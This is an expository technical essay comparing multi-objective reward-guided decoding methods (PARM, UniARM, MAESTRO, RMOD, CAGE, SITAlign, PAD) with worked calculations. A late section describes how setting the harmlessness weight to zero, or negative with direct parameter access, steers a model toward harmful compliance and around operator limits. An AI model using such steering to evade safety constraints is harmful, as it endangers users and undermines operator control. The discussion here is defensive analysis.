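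Each adapted matrix therefore changes linearly with the preference weights, and θ(0.5, 0.5) is exactly the average of θ(1, 0) and θ(0, 1). Rewarded Soups also averages the parameters of language models, but it trains only the endpoints and relies on the averages working without further training. PARM also trains at the points in between. The token rewards do not change linearly, because the effects of the adjustments pass through many layers before reaching the output probabilities.

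### How much the extra matrix adds

Lin and colleagues argue that BWA is more expressive than BA. If b₁, …, b_r are the columns of B and a₁, …, a_r are the rows of A, ordinary LoRA adds up r products, each pairing a column with its own row:

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_ra_r

With W in between, every column of B can combine with every row of A, and the entry wᵢⱼ scales the product bᵢaⱼ. Lin and colleagues prove that these r² products are linearly independent when A and B both have full rank r. Suppose a combination of them with coefficients cᵢⱼ equals zero. Grouping the terms by column gives b₁(c₁₁a₁ + c₁₂a₂ + …) + b₂(c₂₁a₁ + c₂₂a₂ + …) + … = 0. Since the columns of B are independent, each bracket must be zero, and since the rows of A are independent, every coefficient must be zero. At rank 4, the possible additions therefore span 16 dimensions instead of 4.

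This count holds A and B fixed, although training can change them. For any single preference vector, ordinary LoRA could produce the same update by replacing B with BW, and the update has rank at most r either way. The extra matrix W therefore matters only because A and B must stay the same while the preferences change.

Under that restriction it does help. Panacea, an earlier method that trains the language model itself, uses a diagonal matrix in which each preference weight scales one entry. A diagonal matrix can only strengthen or weaken fixed pairings of columns and rows, whereas a full matrix can also change the pairings. With two objectives, however, W₂(α) always lies on the line between M₁ and M₂, so α does not range over all 16 dimensions. The additional dimensions only give training more freedom in placing M₁ and M₂.

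### The training loop

Each training step of PARM has four parts:

1. Sample a preference vector α.
2. Compute W₂(α) and the adapted parameters θ(α).
3. For each objective, draw a batch of comparisons labelled for that objective and compute GenARM's loss with θ(α).
4. Multiply each loss by its preference weight, add the results, and adjust the adapters and the linear layer by gradient descent. The pretrained parameters θ₀ stay frozen.

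If α = (0.7, 0.3) and the losses are 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.90 for harmlessness, the total loss is 0.7 · 0.60 + 0.3 · 0.90 = 0.69. The gradients for M₁ and M₂ both come from this total and are proportional to 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. Harmlessness labels therefore also affect M₁, the helpfulness matrix, whenever both sampled weights are nonzero. With α = (1, 0), the step uses only helpfulness labels and leaves M₂ unchanged.

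Each comparison does not need a label for every objective, since each batch uses labels for only one. A developer could therefore combine a helpfulness dataset with a humour dataset that someone else collected on different prompts. Adding an objective later is harder with PARM than with GenARM, which needs only one more reward model. PARM would need a new matrix M, and the parts that all objectives share would have been trained without the new labels, so developers would probably have to repeat the joint training.

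For the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, Lin and colleagues trained PARM on 8,000 labelled comparisons for two epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of 32. That gives 500 updates, each with its own sampled preference vector. They trained GenARM's two reward models for only one epoch each, so longer training may explain some of PARM's advantage here. In their other experiment, which added humour, they trained every reward model for one epoch, and PARM still did better.

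### UniARM: adjusting shared features

In UniARM, Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's two terms do not cleanly separate shared knowledge from objective-specific knowledge. The shared term may pick up features that matter to only one objective, and the preference-dependent term may fail to capture what distinguishes each objective. They call this feature entanglement and blame it for responses that do not follow the preference vector.

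Their evidence consists of replies to two prompts, each answered at eleven preference vectors. For a prompt built around a sexist stereotype, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 1.0 to 0.9 raised the helpfulness score of PARM's reply from 4.63 to 7.68. For a request for ways to vandalise a classroom, the reply with equal weights scored higher for helpfulness (11.1) than the reply with all the weight on helpfulness (8.3).

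UniARM's replies changed more smoothly, but not always in the right direction. On the first prompt, their helpfulness score rose from −0.36 to 2.67 as the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Two prompts are too few to rule out chance, and scores for finished replies cannot show whether features inside the reward model are entangled. The examples do show that PARM can respond erratically to small changes in α, whatever the cause.

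UniARM has no separate matrix for each objective. It starts from a sentence describing the objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing" for humour. The reward model's embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, turns the description of objective i into a vector oᵢ. The preference weights then mix these vectors:

o′ = α₁o₁ + α₂o₂ + … + α_ko_k

In each adapted layer, a shared adapter first computes features from the layer's input h, in the same way for all preferences:

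h′ = (θ₀ + B₁W₁A₁)h

The mixed description o′ then determines a scaling vector γ and a shift vector η, which change those features one by one:

γ = B₂W_γA₂o′ and η = B₂W_ηA₂o′

h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η

Here ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries. If h′ = (2, −1), γ = (0.5, −0.2) and η = (0, 0.3), the new features are 1.5 · 2 + 0 = 3 and 0.8 · (−1) + 0.3 = −0.5. The 1 in the formula keeps the features at their original scale when γ is zero, which Xie and colleagues say makes early training more stable.

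In PARM, the preference-dependent term extracts its own features from the layer's input. In UniARM, the preferences only strengthen, weaken or shift features that all objectives share, so there are no separate sets of features to become entangled. However, scaling and shifting cannot combine two features into a new one. Both γ and η are proportional to o′, so UniARM, like PARM, interpolates linearly between the single-objective versions of each adapted layer. The two methods differ in what those single-objective versions can be and in how training finds them.

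### A label for the overall preference

UniARM also adds a term to the loss. Existing reward models score both responses in a pair on every objective, and the preference weights combine the scores into an overall winner. The total loss is

α₁ℓ₁ + … + α_kℓ_k + λℓ_α

where ℓ_α is the loss on the overall winners. Xie and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for two objectives and 0.2 for three. They describe the extra term as a way to reduce overfitting to individual objectives.

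The term also brings training closer to a weighted sum of rewards. In the earlier example, one response leads by 4 points on helpfulness and trails by 1 on harmlessness, with α = (0.3, 0.7). The separate labels record only which response wins on each objective, so their weighted loss pushes the predicted probability that this response is preferred towards 30%. But its weighted score is higher by 0.3 · 4 − 0.7 · 1 = 0.5 points, so it wins overall. With λ = 0.5, the combined target is (0.3 + 0.5)/1.5, or 53%, so the model learns to favour this response slightly.

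However, every pair needs scores on all objectives, and those scores need comparable scales. In the classroom example, the replies span about 20 points of helpfulness and 62 points of harmlessness. With scales like these and equal weights, harmlessness would decide most overall winners unless developers rescaled the scores first.

### Parameter counts

For one weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the numbers of trained parameters are:

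- GenARM: k(m + n)r
- PARM: (m + n)(r₁ + r₂) + r₁² + kr₂²
- UniARM: (m + n)(r₁ + r₂) + r₁² + 2r₂²

The table applies these formulas to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with r = 8 for GenARM and r₁ = r₂ = 4 for the others.

| Method | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 10 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 131,072 | 196,608 | 655,360 |
| PARM | 65,584 | 65,600 | 65,712 |
| UniARM | 65,584 | 65,584 | 65,584 |

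PARM and UniARM are the same size with two objectives. Each further objective adds only 16 parameters per matrix to PARM, so UniARM's size advantage is negligible. For a seven-billion-parameter reward model with three objectives, Xie and colleagues report 6.29 million trained parameters for both PARM and UniARM, compared with 18.87 million for GenARM. The difference of 12.6 million is small beside the seven billion frozen parameters. The main saving in computation comes from running those frozen parameters once per token, instead of three times as GenARM does.

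### What has to be recomputed when the weights change

When α changes, the three methods differ in what the software has to update. GenARM changes only the exponents in its decoding rule.

When α changes, PARM needs a new W₂(α) for each adapted matrix. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with three adapted matrices each, so it needs 96 new matrices, with 1,536 entries in total if r₂ = 4. If the software keeps the adapters separate from the pretrained weights, nothing else changes. Adding them into the pretrained weights saves some multiplications at every token, but the software must then rewrite about 1.6 billion entries for each new α.

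UniARM's shared adapter can be merged permanently into the pretrained weights. Each new α then requires new scaling and shift vectors, with about 786,000 entries across the 96 matrices. Xie and colleagues merge these too: they multiply each row of the weight matrix by its scaling factor and add the shift to the layer's constant term. This again requires rewriting about 1.6 billion entries, which the software could avoid by applying the scaling to the layer's output instead.

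Merging makes sense when one user keeps the same preferences for a long conversation. A server that handles many users at once would do better to keep the preference-dependent part separate, since a merged copy of the weights can hold only one preference vector at a time.

Changing the preferences in the middle of a response also makes some stored computations out of date. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens so they don't have to recompute them. In PARM and UniARM, the reward model's keys and values depend on α, so after a change the stored ones reflect the old preferences. The software can either rerun the reward model over the whole prefix or continue with a mixture of old and new keys and values, whose effect on the scores is hard to predict. GenARM avoids this problem because its reward models never receive α. The base model's stored keys and values remain valid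 with all three methods.

### Which preference vectors to train on

The reward model is trained on a limited sample of preference vectors but has to handle all the others too. Lin et al. and Xie et al. specify only that α comes from the set of valid preference vectors, which normally means uniform sampling.

A common way to sample preference vectors is to draw them from a Dirichlet distribution. In its symmetric form, one number, c, controls whether the vectors tend to be balanced or extreme. The table shows the effect of c with two objectives.

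| c | One weight between 0.3 and 0.7 | One weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 41% |
| 1 (uniform) | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.2% |

Uniform sampling produces fewer extreme preference vectors as the number of objectives grows. One weight exceeds 0.9 in 20% of vectors with two objectives, 3% with three and 0.05% with five.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues showed that the best value of c depends on the objectives. They trained a language model to follow weights in its prompt and tried all three values. On harmlessness and helpfulness, c = 5 gave the best Pareto front. On humour and helpfulness, it gave the worst, and the front shrank to a small region. Using c = 0.5 restored much of the spread. They also note that an earlier method, MO-ODPO, did best with c = 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

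Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning*, had already argued that no fixed Dirichlet distribution suits every problem. They worked with image-classification networks and synthetic optimisation problems. After each epoch, their method selects the preference vectors whose results are on or near the current Pareto front and well spread along it. It then fits a mixture of Dirichlet distributions to them and samples the next epoch's vectors from that mixture. The mixture allows for disconnected fronts. *Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* (2024) also replaces uniform sampling, aiming to make training converge faster.

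### MAESTRO: training on the preferences served worst

Training on an average over preference vectors can produce a model that does poorly on a small group of them. Suppose 90% of the sampled vectors are easy and 10% are hard. One model gets a weighted reward of 6 on the easy vectors and 1 on the hard ones, and another gets 5 and 2. Training favors the first because its average is higher, 5.5 against 4.7, even though it does worse on the hard vectors. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

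Their method, MAESTRO, changes the sampling distribution during training. It gives each objective its own Dirichlet parameter cᵢ, and all of these start at 1. Each iteration has two stages:

1. The language model answers eight prompts under preference vectors from the current distribution. Reward models score the answers, and the software replaces each score with a smoothed rank within the batch, so that objectives with large numerical scores do not dominate. It then multiplies each cᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if cᵢ increased, and η is the step size. This moves the distribution towards vectors with low scores.
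2. The software samples vectors for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and trains the language model on them with reinforcement learning.

Sampling preference vectors from a distribution avoids training only on the worst vector, which could jump from one part of the range to another between iterations.

On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues compared this with the three fixed distributions, keeping the rest of the method the same. The improvement was modest for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger for humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the whole Pareto front.

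They also compared MAESTRO with other methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward at any tested preference vector, averaged over five training runs, was 0.76 on harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.08 on humour and helpfulness. The best competitor, a variant of Rewarded Soups, reached 0.41 and 0.67. On summarisation, where the objectives barely conflict, the same competitor did better, with −0.18 against −0.28 for MAESTRO. The methods differ in training as well as sampling, so the test against fixed distributions is better evidence for the sampling.

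A low weighted reward does not always mean a preference vector needs more training. In the earlier example about hunting, the best available response had a weighted score of 9 or 10 when only one objective mattered, but 7 when both mattered equally. Even a perfect model would score lowest near the middle, so MAESTRO could train there when training elsewhere would help more. Comparing each score with the best achievable one would avoid this, but finding that score requires a separate model for each preference vector.

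### Applying this to reward models

The argument about averages applies to PARM and UniARM, since both minimise an average loss over sampled preference vectors. Trying different values of c would be easy, because this changes only the first step of the training loop. But their published ablations, which remove or replace parts of a method to test how much each part matters, vary the adapters and the loss, not the sampling.

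The effect may be smaller in PARM and UniARM than in MAESTRO. A language model given weights in its prompt can respond to them in any way it has learned, and may respond badly to weights it has rarely seen. In PARM and UniARM, the adapted matrices at every α are averages of those at the corners, so training at one preference vector also changes the matrices at others. Humour might still need more extreme vectors than harmlessness does, but a result from prompt-conditioned language models cannot show whether it does.

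MAESTRO's moving distribution would be harder to apply to reward-model training. MAESTRO trains a language model, which generates answers that reward models can score. A reward model in training has only its loss on labelled comparisons, and a high loss is a poor sign that a preference vector needs more training. If two objectives have opposite labels for a pair, the lowest possible loss is 0 when one objective has all the weight, 0.33 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 with equal weights. A method that favoured the preference vectors with the highest loss would therefore move towards equal weights even if the model could not improve there.

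Developers could subtract this unavoidable part of the loss, which they can calculate when the same pairs have labels for every objective. They could also generate guided text during training and score that, which is closer to what MAESTRO does. The second option would require running the base model throughout training, and the resulting distribution might suit only that base model and guidance strength.

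## What to do when objectives conflict

GenARM, PARM and UniARM all handle conflicts between objectives with a weighted sum, so a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. The gain needed to offset a given loss depends on both the weights and the scales of the rewards.

### Rewards on different scales

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores among the candidate responses. If helpfulness scores vary by about one point and harmlessness scores by about ten, equal weights have the same effect as weighting helpfulness at 9% and harmlessness at 91% when their scores are equally spread.

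In one system, a small model generates seven continuations at each step, and three reward models score them. The typical standard deviation of the scores was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Under equal weights, harmlessness would have 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty only 9%.

The proposed remedy is to subtract each objective's average across the seven candidates from its scores, then divide by the standard deviation, before applying the weights. In a test without this step, an AI judge's average score for honesty fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and its average score for quality fell from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety barely changed. The rule predicts this pattern, but the test also removed a second normalisation elsewhere in the system, which may explain part of the drop.

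Even with normalisation, the weights had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.65, lower than the 0.69 from two mixed preference vectors. Normalising within each batch can also make trivial differences count as much as serious ones, because when all seven candidates are about equally harmless, their differences are divided by a tiny standard deviation. A fixed scale avoids this, but developers need to know the range of each reward in advance. When Lee and colleagues replaced MAESTRO's within-batch ranks with a fixed scale, the Pareto fronts were similar.

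### Balanced responses that no weights select

Suppose three responses score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.4, 1.4) on two objectives. All three are on the Pareto front. If the objectives have weights a and 1 − a, the weighted scores are 3a, 3(1 − a) and 1.4. The larger of the first two is always at least 1.5, so the balanced response never has the highest weighted score. If it scored (1.6, 1.6), it would have the highest only when a is between about 0.47 and 0.53.

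On a plot of the two rewards, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and the chosen response is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. A response that lies in a dent between two others is therefore never chosen. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses this argument against fixed weights. *SURF* (2026) addresses the milder problem that repeated runs with different weights can sample the front unevenly.

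The usual reply is that a model can randomise. If it gives each extreme response half the time, its average score is (1.5, 1.5), which beats the balanced response on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the set of achievable averages is convex when policies can be random, so weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. *Panacea* (2024) makes a similar argument for language models.

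This argument is correct about averages, but a person who asks once gets one response, and it will fail completely on one objective. This limit on single responses may not matter much for humour, where a mixture of funny and serious responses could suit someone well, but it does matter for safety, because giving harmful responses half the time is not a compromise.

The limit is less strict in reward-guided decoding, which usually samples responses instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the three responses are equally likely under the base model, equal weights and β = 1 give the balanced one a probability of 0.31 and each of the others 0.34. The balanced response can stay the most likely of the three if its probability under the base model is high enough. But whatever the weights, guidance makes it less likely relative to at least one of the extremes.

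Other ways of combining scores do select the balanced response. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items, uses a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the mean is 0 for each extreme response and 1.4 for the balanced one. GenARM also multiplies powers, but it uses probabilities instead of scores, which is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of its log-probability rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists further alternatives, including Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal point is (3, 3) and the weights are equal, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.8 for the balanced response and 1.5 for each extreme response.

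These rules are harder to apply one token at a time. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that non-linear combinations break the additivity that step-by-step value calculations depend on. If one token earns (3, 0) and the next earns (0, 3), the total is (3, 3), so the lower total score is 3. But each token's own lower score is 0, so a method that considered only the current token would rate both tokens as failures.

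### Guarding the worst-served objective

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) is meant for cases where nobody knows the right weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, look for the policy π that does best under the least favourable weights w:

max over π, min over w: (1/β) · [w₁V₁(π) + … + w_kV_k(π)] − KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here Vᵢ(π) is the expected final reward for objective i if π chooses the next block of tokens and the base model writes the rest. The least favourable w puts all its weight on the objective with the lowest value, so π has to raise that value.

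Swapping the order of max and min doesn't change the result. For any fixed weights w, the usual formula then gives the best policy, with each block's weighted value as its reward. Substituting that policy back leaves a convex problem whose only unknowns are the k weights. At the solution, all objectives with non-zero weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have higher expected values.

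In the main experiments, the base model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, and each objective's value function scores them. The software starts from equal weights, adjusts them in small steps towards the solution, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. It repeats this for the next block, so an objective that has fallen behind gains weight.

RMOD still chooses each block by a weighted sum, so it would never pick a block scoring (1.4, 1.4) when blocks scoring (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both available. Any balance must come from changing the weights between blocks. Son and colleagues also report that weak guidance keeps the weights nearly equal. The small steps probably cause this, because an exact solution with very weak guidance would put all the weight on the objective on which the base model does worst.

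One test of RMOD used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. GPT-4o scored each response on both, and a response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the base model's two scores. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same kind of decoding with equal weights. With about a thousand prompts, that difference could be chance. RMOD's advantage was clearer when the reward models scored the responses, but those models had also supplied the training targets for the value functions.

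With five objectives, equal weights improved the other four at the cost of safety, while RMOD raised the lowest score. RMOD also outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both methods did worse as the number grew. Computing RMOD's weights added less than 4.5% to the time of ordinary blockwise decoding, which was itself about ten times slower than using the base model alone.

RMOD does not accept a preference vector, so a user who cares mainly about humour cannot specify that. It also needs rewards on comparable scales, because otherwise the "worst" objective may just be the one whose rewards have the lowest numbers. Son and colleagues normalised the rewards in the five-objective test for this reason.

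### CAGE: an equilibrium at every token

CAGE, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the user's weights but replaces the sum with a game. The idea comes from common agency in economics, where several parties each offer payments to influence one agent. In CAGE, the parties are the objectives and the agent is the base model. For each token:

1. The base model supplies its 50 most probable next tokens.
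2. Each objective's reward model gives every candidate v a score qⱼ(v), the logarithm of its own probability for v divided by the base model's.
3. The software assigns each objective an incentive yⱼ(v) for every candidate, between zero and αⱼqⱼ(v). This range requires scores of zero or more, so an implementation has to shift any negative ones first.
4. The incentives for each candidate add up to Y(v), and the new probabilities are proportional to π_base(v) · exp(Y(v)/β).
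5. For each objective in turn, the software holds the other incentives fixed and maximises the expected value of αⱼqⱼ(v) − yⱼ(v) under the new probabilities. It repeats this until the incentives settle.

At the resulting equilibrium, no objective can increase its payoff by changing only its own incentives. The table shows an example with two tokens and β = 1.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
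| Base model's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted helpfulness score | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted harmlessness score | 0 | 2 |
| Helpfulness incentive | 1.11 | 0 |
| Harmlessness incentive | 0 | 0.47 |
| Probability with CAGE | **0.65** | 0.35 |
| Probability with a weighted sum | **0.88** | 0.12 |

The incentives stay well below their limits because the payoff calculation subtracts them. Raising the helpfulness incentive to 2 would increase token A's probability to 0.82, but the payoff would fall from 0.65 · (4 − 1.11), or 1.89, to 0.82 · (4 − 2), or 1.64.

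### Whether CAGE goes beyond a weighted sum

Despite Chen and colleagues' objection to weighted sums, their Theorem 3 states that the equilibrium maximises

E[α₁q₁(v) + … + α_kq_k(v)] − kβ · KL(π ‖ π_base) − kβ · max over v of log(π_base(v)/π(v))

The first term is the ordinary weighted sum. The second is the usual penalty for leaving the base model, multiplied by the number of objectives. The third penalises making any candidate much less likely than it was under the base model, which helps preserve variety. If the theorem were right, CAGE would be a weighted sum with a stronger pull towards the base model. How a token's total score was divided among the objectives would make no difference, so the game could not detect conflicts that a weighted sum misses.

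However, the theorem does not hold in general. Its proof treats one term as a constant even though it contains π, the distribution being optimised. In the two-token example, the theorem's formula gives each token a probability of 0.5, but the game gives 0.65 and 0.35.

The game's result also depends on how each token's total score is divided between the objectives. Suppose the weighted helpfulness scores were 4 for A and 2 for B, and both harmlessness scores were zero. The totals would be the same as before, but the game would give each token a probability of 0.5. CAGE therefore responds to conflict in a way that a weighted sum cannot.

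It is less clear that this response serves the user. The incentives are not real payments, so there is no obvious reason to subtract them as costs. In the first example, they weaken the steering towards token A, which has the higher weighted score. The argument for CAGE therefore rests on its test results, which were mostly better than those of GenARM and PARM. CAGE was also slower, taking 67.0 seconds per prompt in Chen and colleagues' measurements, compared with 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM.

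CAGE+ replaces the separate reward models with one preference-conditioned reward model, using PARM's architecture and training. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the software queries it at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to get a score for each objective, then computes the equilibrium as before. It uses the user's preference vector only to set the limits on the incentives. CAGE+ therefore never queries the reward model for a compromise between objectives, although PARM's training was designed to produce a model that can provide one. CAGE+ uses less memory than CAGE, but it still needs the reward model's output for every objective at each token.

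### When a user sets harmlessness to zero

All the methods that accept a preference vector treat harmlessness like any other objective, so a user can set its weight to zero. In CAGE, this limits the harmlessness incentive to zero. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Alpaca-7B guided by PARM was asked for help with committing a financial crime undetected. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggested several ways to do it. With equal weights it mostly gave advice on staying honest, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused.

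When harmlessness has zero weight, the reward model can push the base model towards harmful answers that it would not have given alone. At (1, 0), PARM's training uses only helpfulness labels, and a labeller who ignores harm may well prefer a response that complies with a harmful request.

The effect of changing the weights depends on the system. In the tests by Karmakar and colleagues, the average safety score was 0.955 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.973 with all of it on harmlessness. Their system chooses among continuations proposed by an instruction-tuned Qwen model, so it can only select text that this model was already likely to write. But only a third of the prompts were chosen to test harmlessness, and the average could hide serious failures.

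Chen and colleagues warn that people could use this kind of steering to bypass safety constraints. Whoever runs the system therefore has reason to restrict what users can choose.

### Minimum weights, thresholds and operator limits

The simplest restriction is a minimum weight. An operator could require at least 0.3 for harmlessness and let users divide the remaining 0.7. But a weighted sum still allows trade-offs. If all of the 0.7 goes to helpfulness, a harmful response that scores 15 points higher than a safer one on helpfulness and 30 points lower on harmlessness still wins, because 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 exceeds 0.3 × 30 = 9. The protection also depends on the reward scales, so a minimum of 0.3 could be strict in one system and have almost no effect in another.

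There seem to be no published tests of minimum weights for guided decoding. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one gave better results on the prioritised objective than increasing its weight. By analogy, an operator could count helpfulness only when a response is safe enough, but the experiments involved training a model, not steering a frozen one.

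A threshold sets a minimum for an objective directly. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of every other reward above a set level. To choose the level for harmlessness, the researchers scored responses from Zephyr-7B with a reward model whose scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so up to a tenth of the responses above that threshold may still be harmful.

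SITAlign turns each threshold into a weight and recomputes it at every token. The weight is zero if the requirement is already met and positive otherwise. The decoding rule is still a weighted sum, but the user or operator sets the required level instead of the weight. The software approximates the weight because solving for it exactly at every token would take too long.

SITAlign's constraint applies to the average score across possible responses. If 80% of them score −6 and 20% score −36, the worst possible score, the average is −12 and the constraint is still satisfied. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) is stricter because it applies a threshold to the reasoning a model has written so far. Even so, the share of safe responses levelled off at about 90% above the threshold, and the method works only as well as its safety reward model.

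SITAlign's main comparison was with multi-objective decoding (MOD), Shi and colleagues' method of combining the outputs of separately trained models in fixed proportions. GPT-4 compared both with a baseline model. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties was 22.3% higher on helpfulness, but MOD did better on harmlessness. The researchers had set SITAlign's threshold to require its responses to match or beat the baseline on harmlessness only half the time, a weak safety standard. Because the two methods struck different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, the result does not show that a threshold is better than a well-chosen weight.

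A stricter option is to discard any candidate below a safety threshold before applying the user's weights, so that helpfulness cannot compensate for a low safety score. Karmakar and colleagues suggest such a filter because their system sometimes accepted mildly harmful continuations when it should have declined, but they did not test one. A filter would still miss harmful text if the reward model gave it too high a safety score, and the operator would need a fallback, such as a refusal, for steps where every candidate fails.

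An operator could also leave harmlessness out of the preference vector and apply a separate harmlessness reward model at a fixed strength while users set the other weights. This would stop users from lowering the weight on harmlessness, but a strong enough preference for another objective could still outweigh it.

These limits hold only while the operator controls the software. Leaving extreme preference vectors out of PARM's training would not prevent their use later, because PARM's preference-dependent matrix is a weighted average of one matrix per objective. Anyone with the parameters could set the harmlessness weight to zero or make it negative.

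## Stating preferences as weights or in words

A preference vector requires users to state what they want as numbers, but most people would find it easier to write a sentence, such as "keep it short and explain it to a beginner".

Weights express amounts well. A user can raise the weight on humour from 0.3 to 0.4, read the result and adjust the weight again. Sentences can express many more kinds of preference. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists 107 preferences that occur in Multifaceted-Bench, including metaphors, explanations for novices and a willingness to admit mistakes. A system based on weights would need a reward for each one, and its users would have to set 107 numbers. But proportions are hard to put into words. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* that weights such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) have no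 natural equivalent as a single instruction.

Users who set weights have to know which objectives the system offers and which responses each reward model scores highly. They can learn the effect of a particular number only by trying it. Users who describe their preferences in words instead need to know only what they want, but the model has to interpret the description. For example, "concise but thorough" doesn't specify which quality should take priority when the two conflict.

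The preference vector has no entry for an objective that training did not cover, so the user can at least see that the system does not offer it. This is true even of UniARM, which starts from written descriptions of its objectives but still takes weights over a fixed set. A system that takes preferences in words accepts any request, and the user may not notice when it interprets one incorrectly.

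Writing the weights into the prompt can combine the advantages of weights and words if the language model is trained on such prompts, as Lee and colleagues did. It works less well without that training. Luo and colleagues asked a Qwen3-8B without it for different mixtures of helpfulness and humour, varying the weights in steps of 0.2. Its responses earned high rewards but were unevenly spread along the Pareto front, so changing the numbers gave little control over the balance.

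### Why 0.7 does not mean 70%

Weights set an exchange rate between rewards. With 0.7 on humour and 0.3 on helpfulness, a gain of 3 points in humour makes up for a loss of 7 in helpfulness. How funny the response is also depends on which responses are available, so different weights can select the same response, as helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.7 do in the earlier example about hunting.

The weight also doesn't set how often a user gets a funny response. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a funny response and a serious one, and the funny one scores 3 points higher on humour and 3 points lower on helpfulness. The table shows how often guided sampling returns the funny response when humour has a weight of 0.7.

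| Situation | Probability of the funny response |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 77% |
| β = 0.5 (stronger guidance) | 92% |
| β = 2 (weaker guidance) | 65% |
| β = 1, but it trails by 6 points on helpfulness | 57% |
| β = 1, but the base model makes it ten times less likely than the serious one | 25% |

"70% of the possible humour" has no clear meaning either, because reward scores have no natural zero.

Objectives can also overlap. Pan and colleagues studied this with activation steering, which adds a learned direction to a model's internal state for each value a user wants to emphasise. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a push of 1 along the first also moves the state by 0.7 along the second. Their correction cancels this extra movement by pushing 1.96 along the first and −1.37 along the second.

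They tested it with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 questions about climate policy, steering towards one of four values at a time. AI judges compared the steered responses with unsteered ones. Without the correction, the steered response put more emphasis on the chosen value in 55.2% of comparisons, and on each of the other values in 49.4% on average. With the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%, so most of the improvement came from suppressing the other values. Even with all the weight on one value, the judges saw more of it only slightly more often than chance. Reward-guided decoding works differently, but its objectives can overlap too.

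### PAD: turning a written preference into weights

PAD combines the two approaches by letting the user write a preference, which a reward model then converts into weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, a different group from the one behind CAGE, define the reward for token v after prefix s as

r(p, s, v) = w_p · φ(s, v)

Here p is the written preference, such as "expert and comprehensive". The list φ(s, v) contains features of the text, and w_p measures how desirable each feature is under p. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the preference changes, only w_p has to change.

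Suppose the two features are expertise and playfulness. "Photosynthesis" has features (1.5, −0.5), and "sunshine" has (−0.5, 1). A preference for serious, expert text might become w_p = (1, −0.5), which gives "photosynthesis" a reward of 1.75 and "sunshine" a reward of −1. A preference for something cheerful and simple might become w_p = (−0.5, 1), which gives them rewards of −1.25 and 1.25. In PAD, training determines the features, and they need not have names.

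The reward model is a Llama-3-8B model with an extra layer that turns written preferences into weights, w_p. Training uses about 225,000 comparisons in two stages. The first stage sets every entry of w_p to one and trains the model to learn general features. The second freezes those features and trains only the extra layer. Each feature is a log-ratio between the trained model and the copy it started from.

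During decoding, PAD takes the base model's ten most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest

log π_base(v|s) + (1/β) · w_p · φ(s, v)

This separation is meant to help with new preferences, which need only a new w_p if the features already capture what matters. Chen and colleagues show that the total reward lost on a new preference is at most the number of tokens, times the largest possible size of φ, times the distance from the new w_p to the nearest one already learned. The method should therefore work well for preferences close to a familiar one. The bound assumes that the features can express the new preference and that the extra layer has converted the words correctly, which are the two things most likely to fail.

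The test of PAD on new preferences used three dimensions that had not been defined for training: expert or elementary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the base model's for all eight combinations. PAD had a higher win rate on every combination than both a plain prompt and MetaAligner, a model trained to rewrite responses. But the training data included ratings for complexity and verbosity, which are close to the first two dimensions, so the test is better evidence that PAD can handle new combinations and wordings than that it can handle entirely new objectives.

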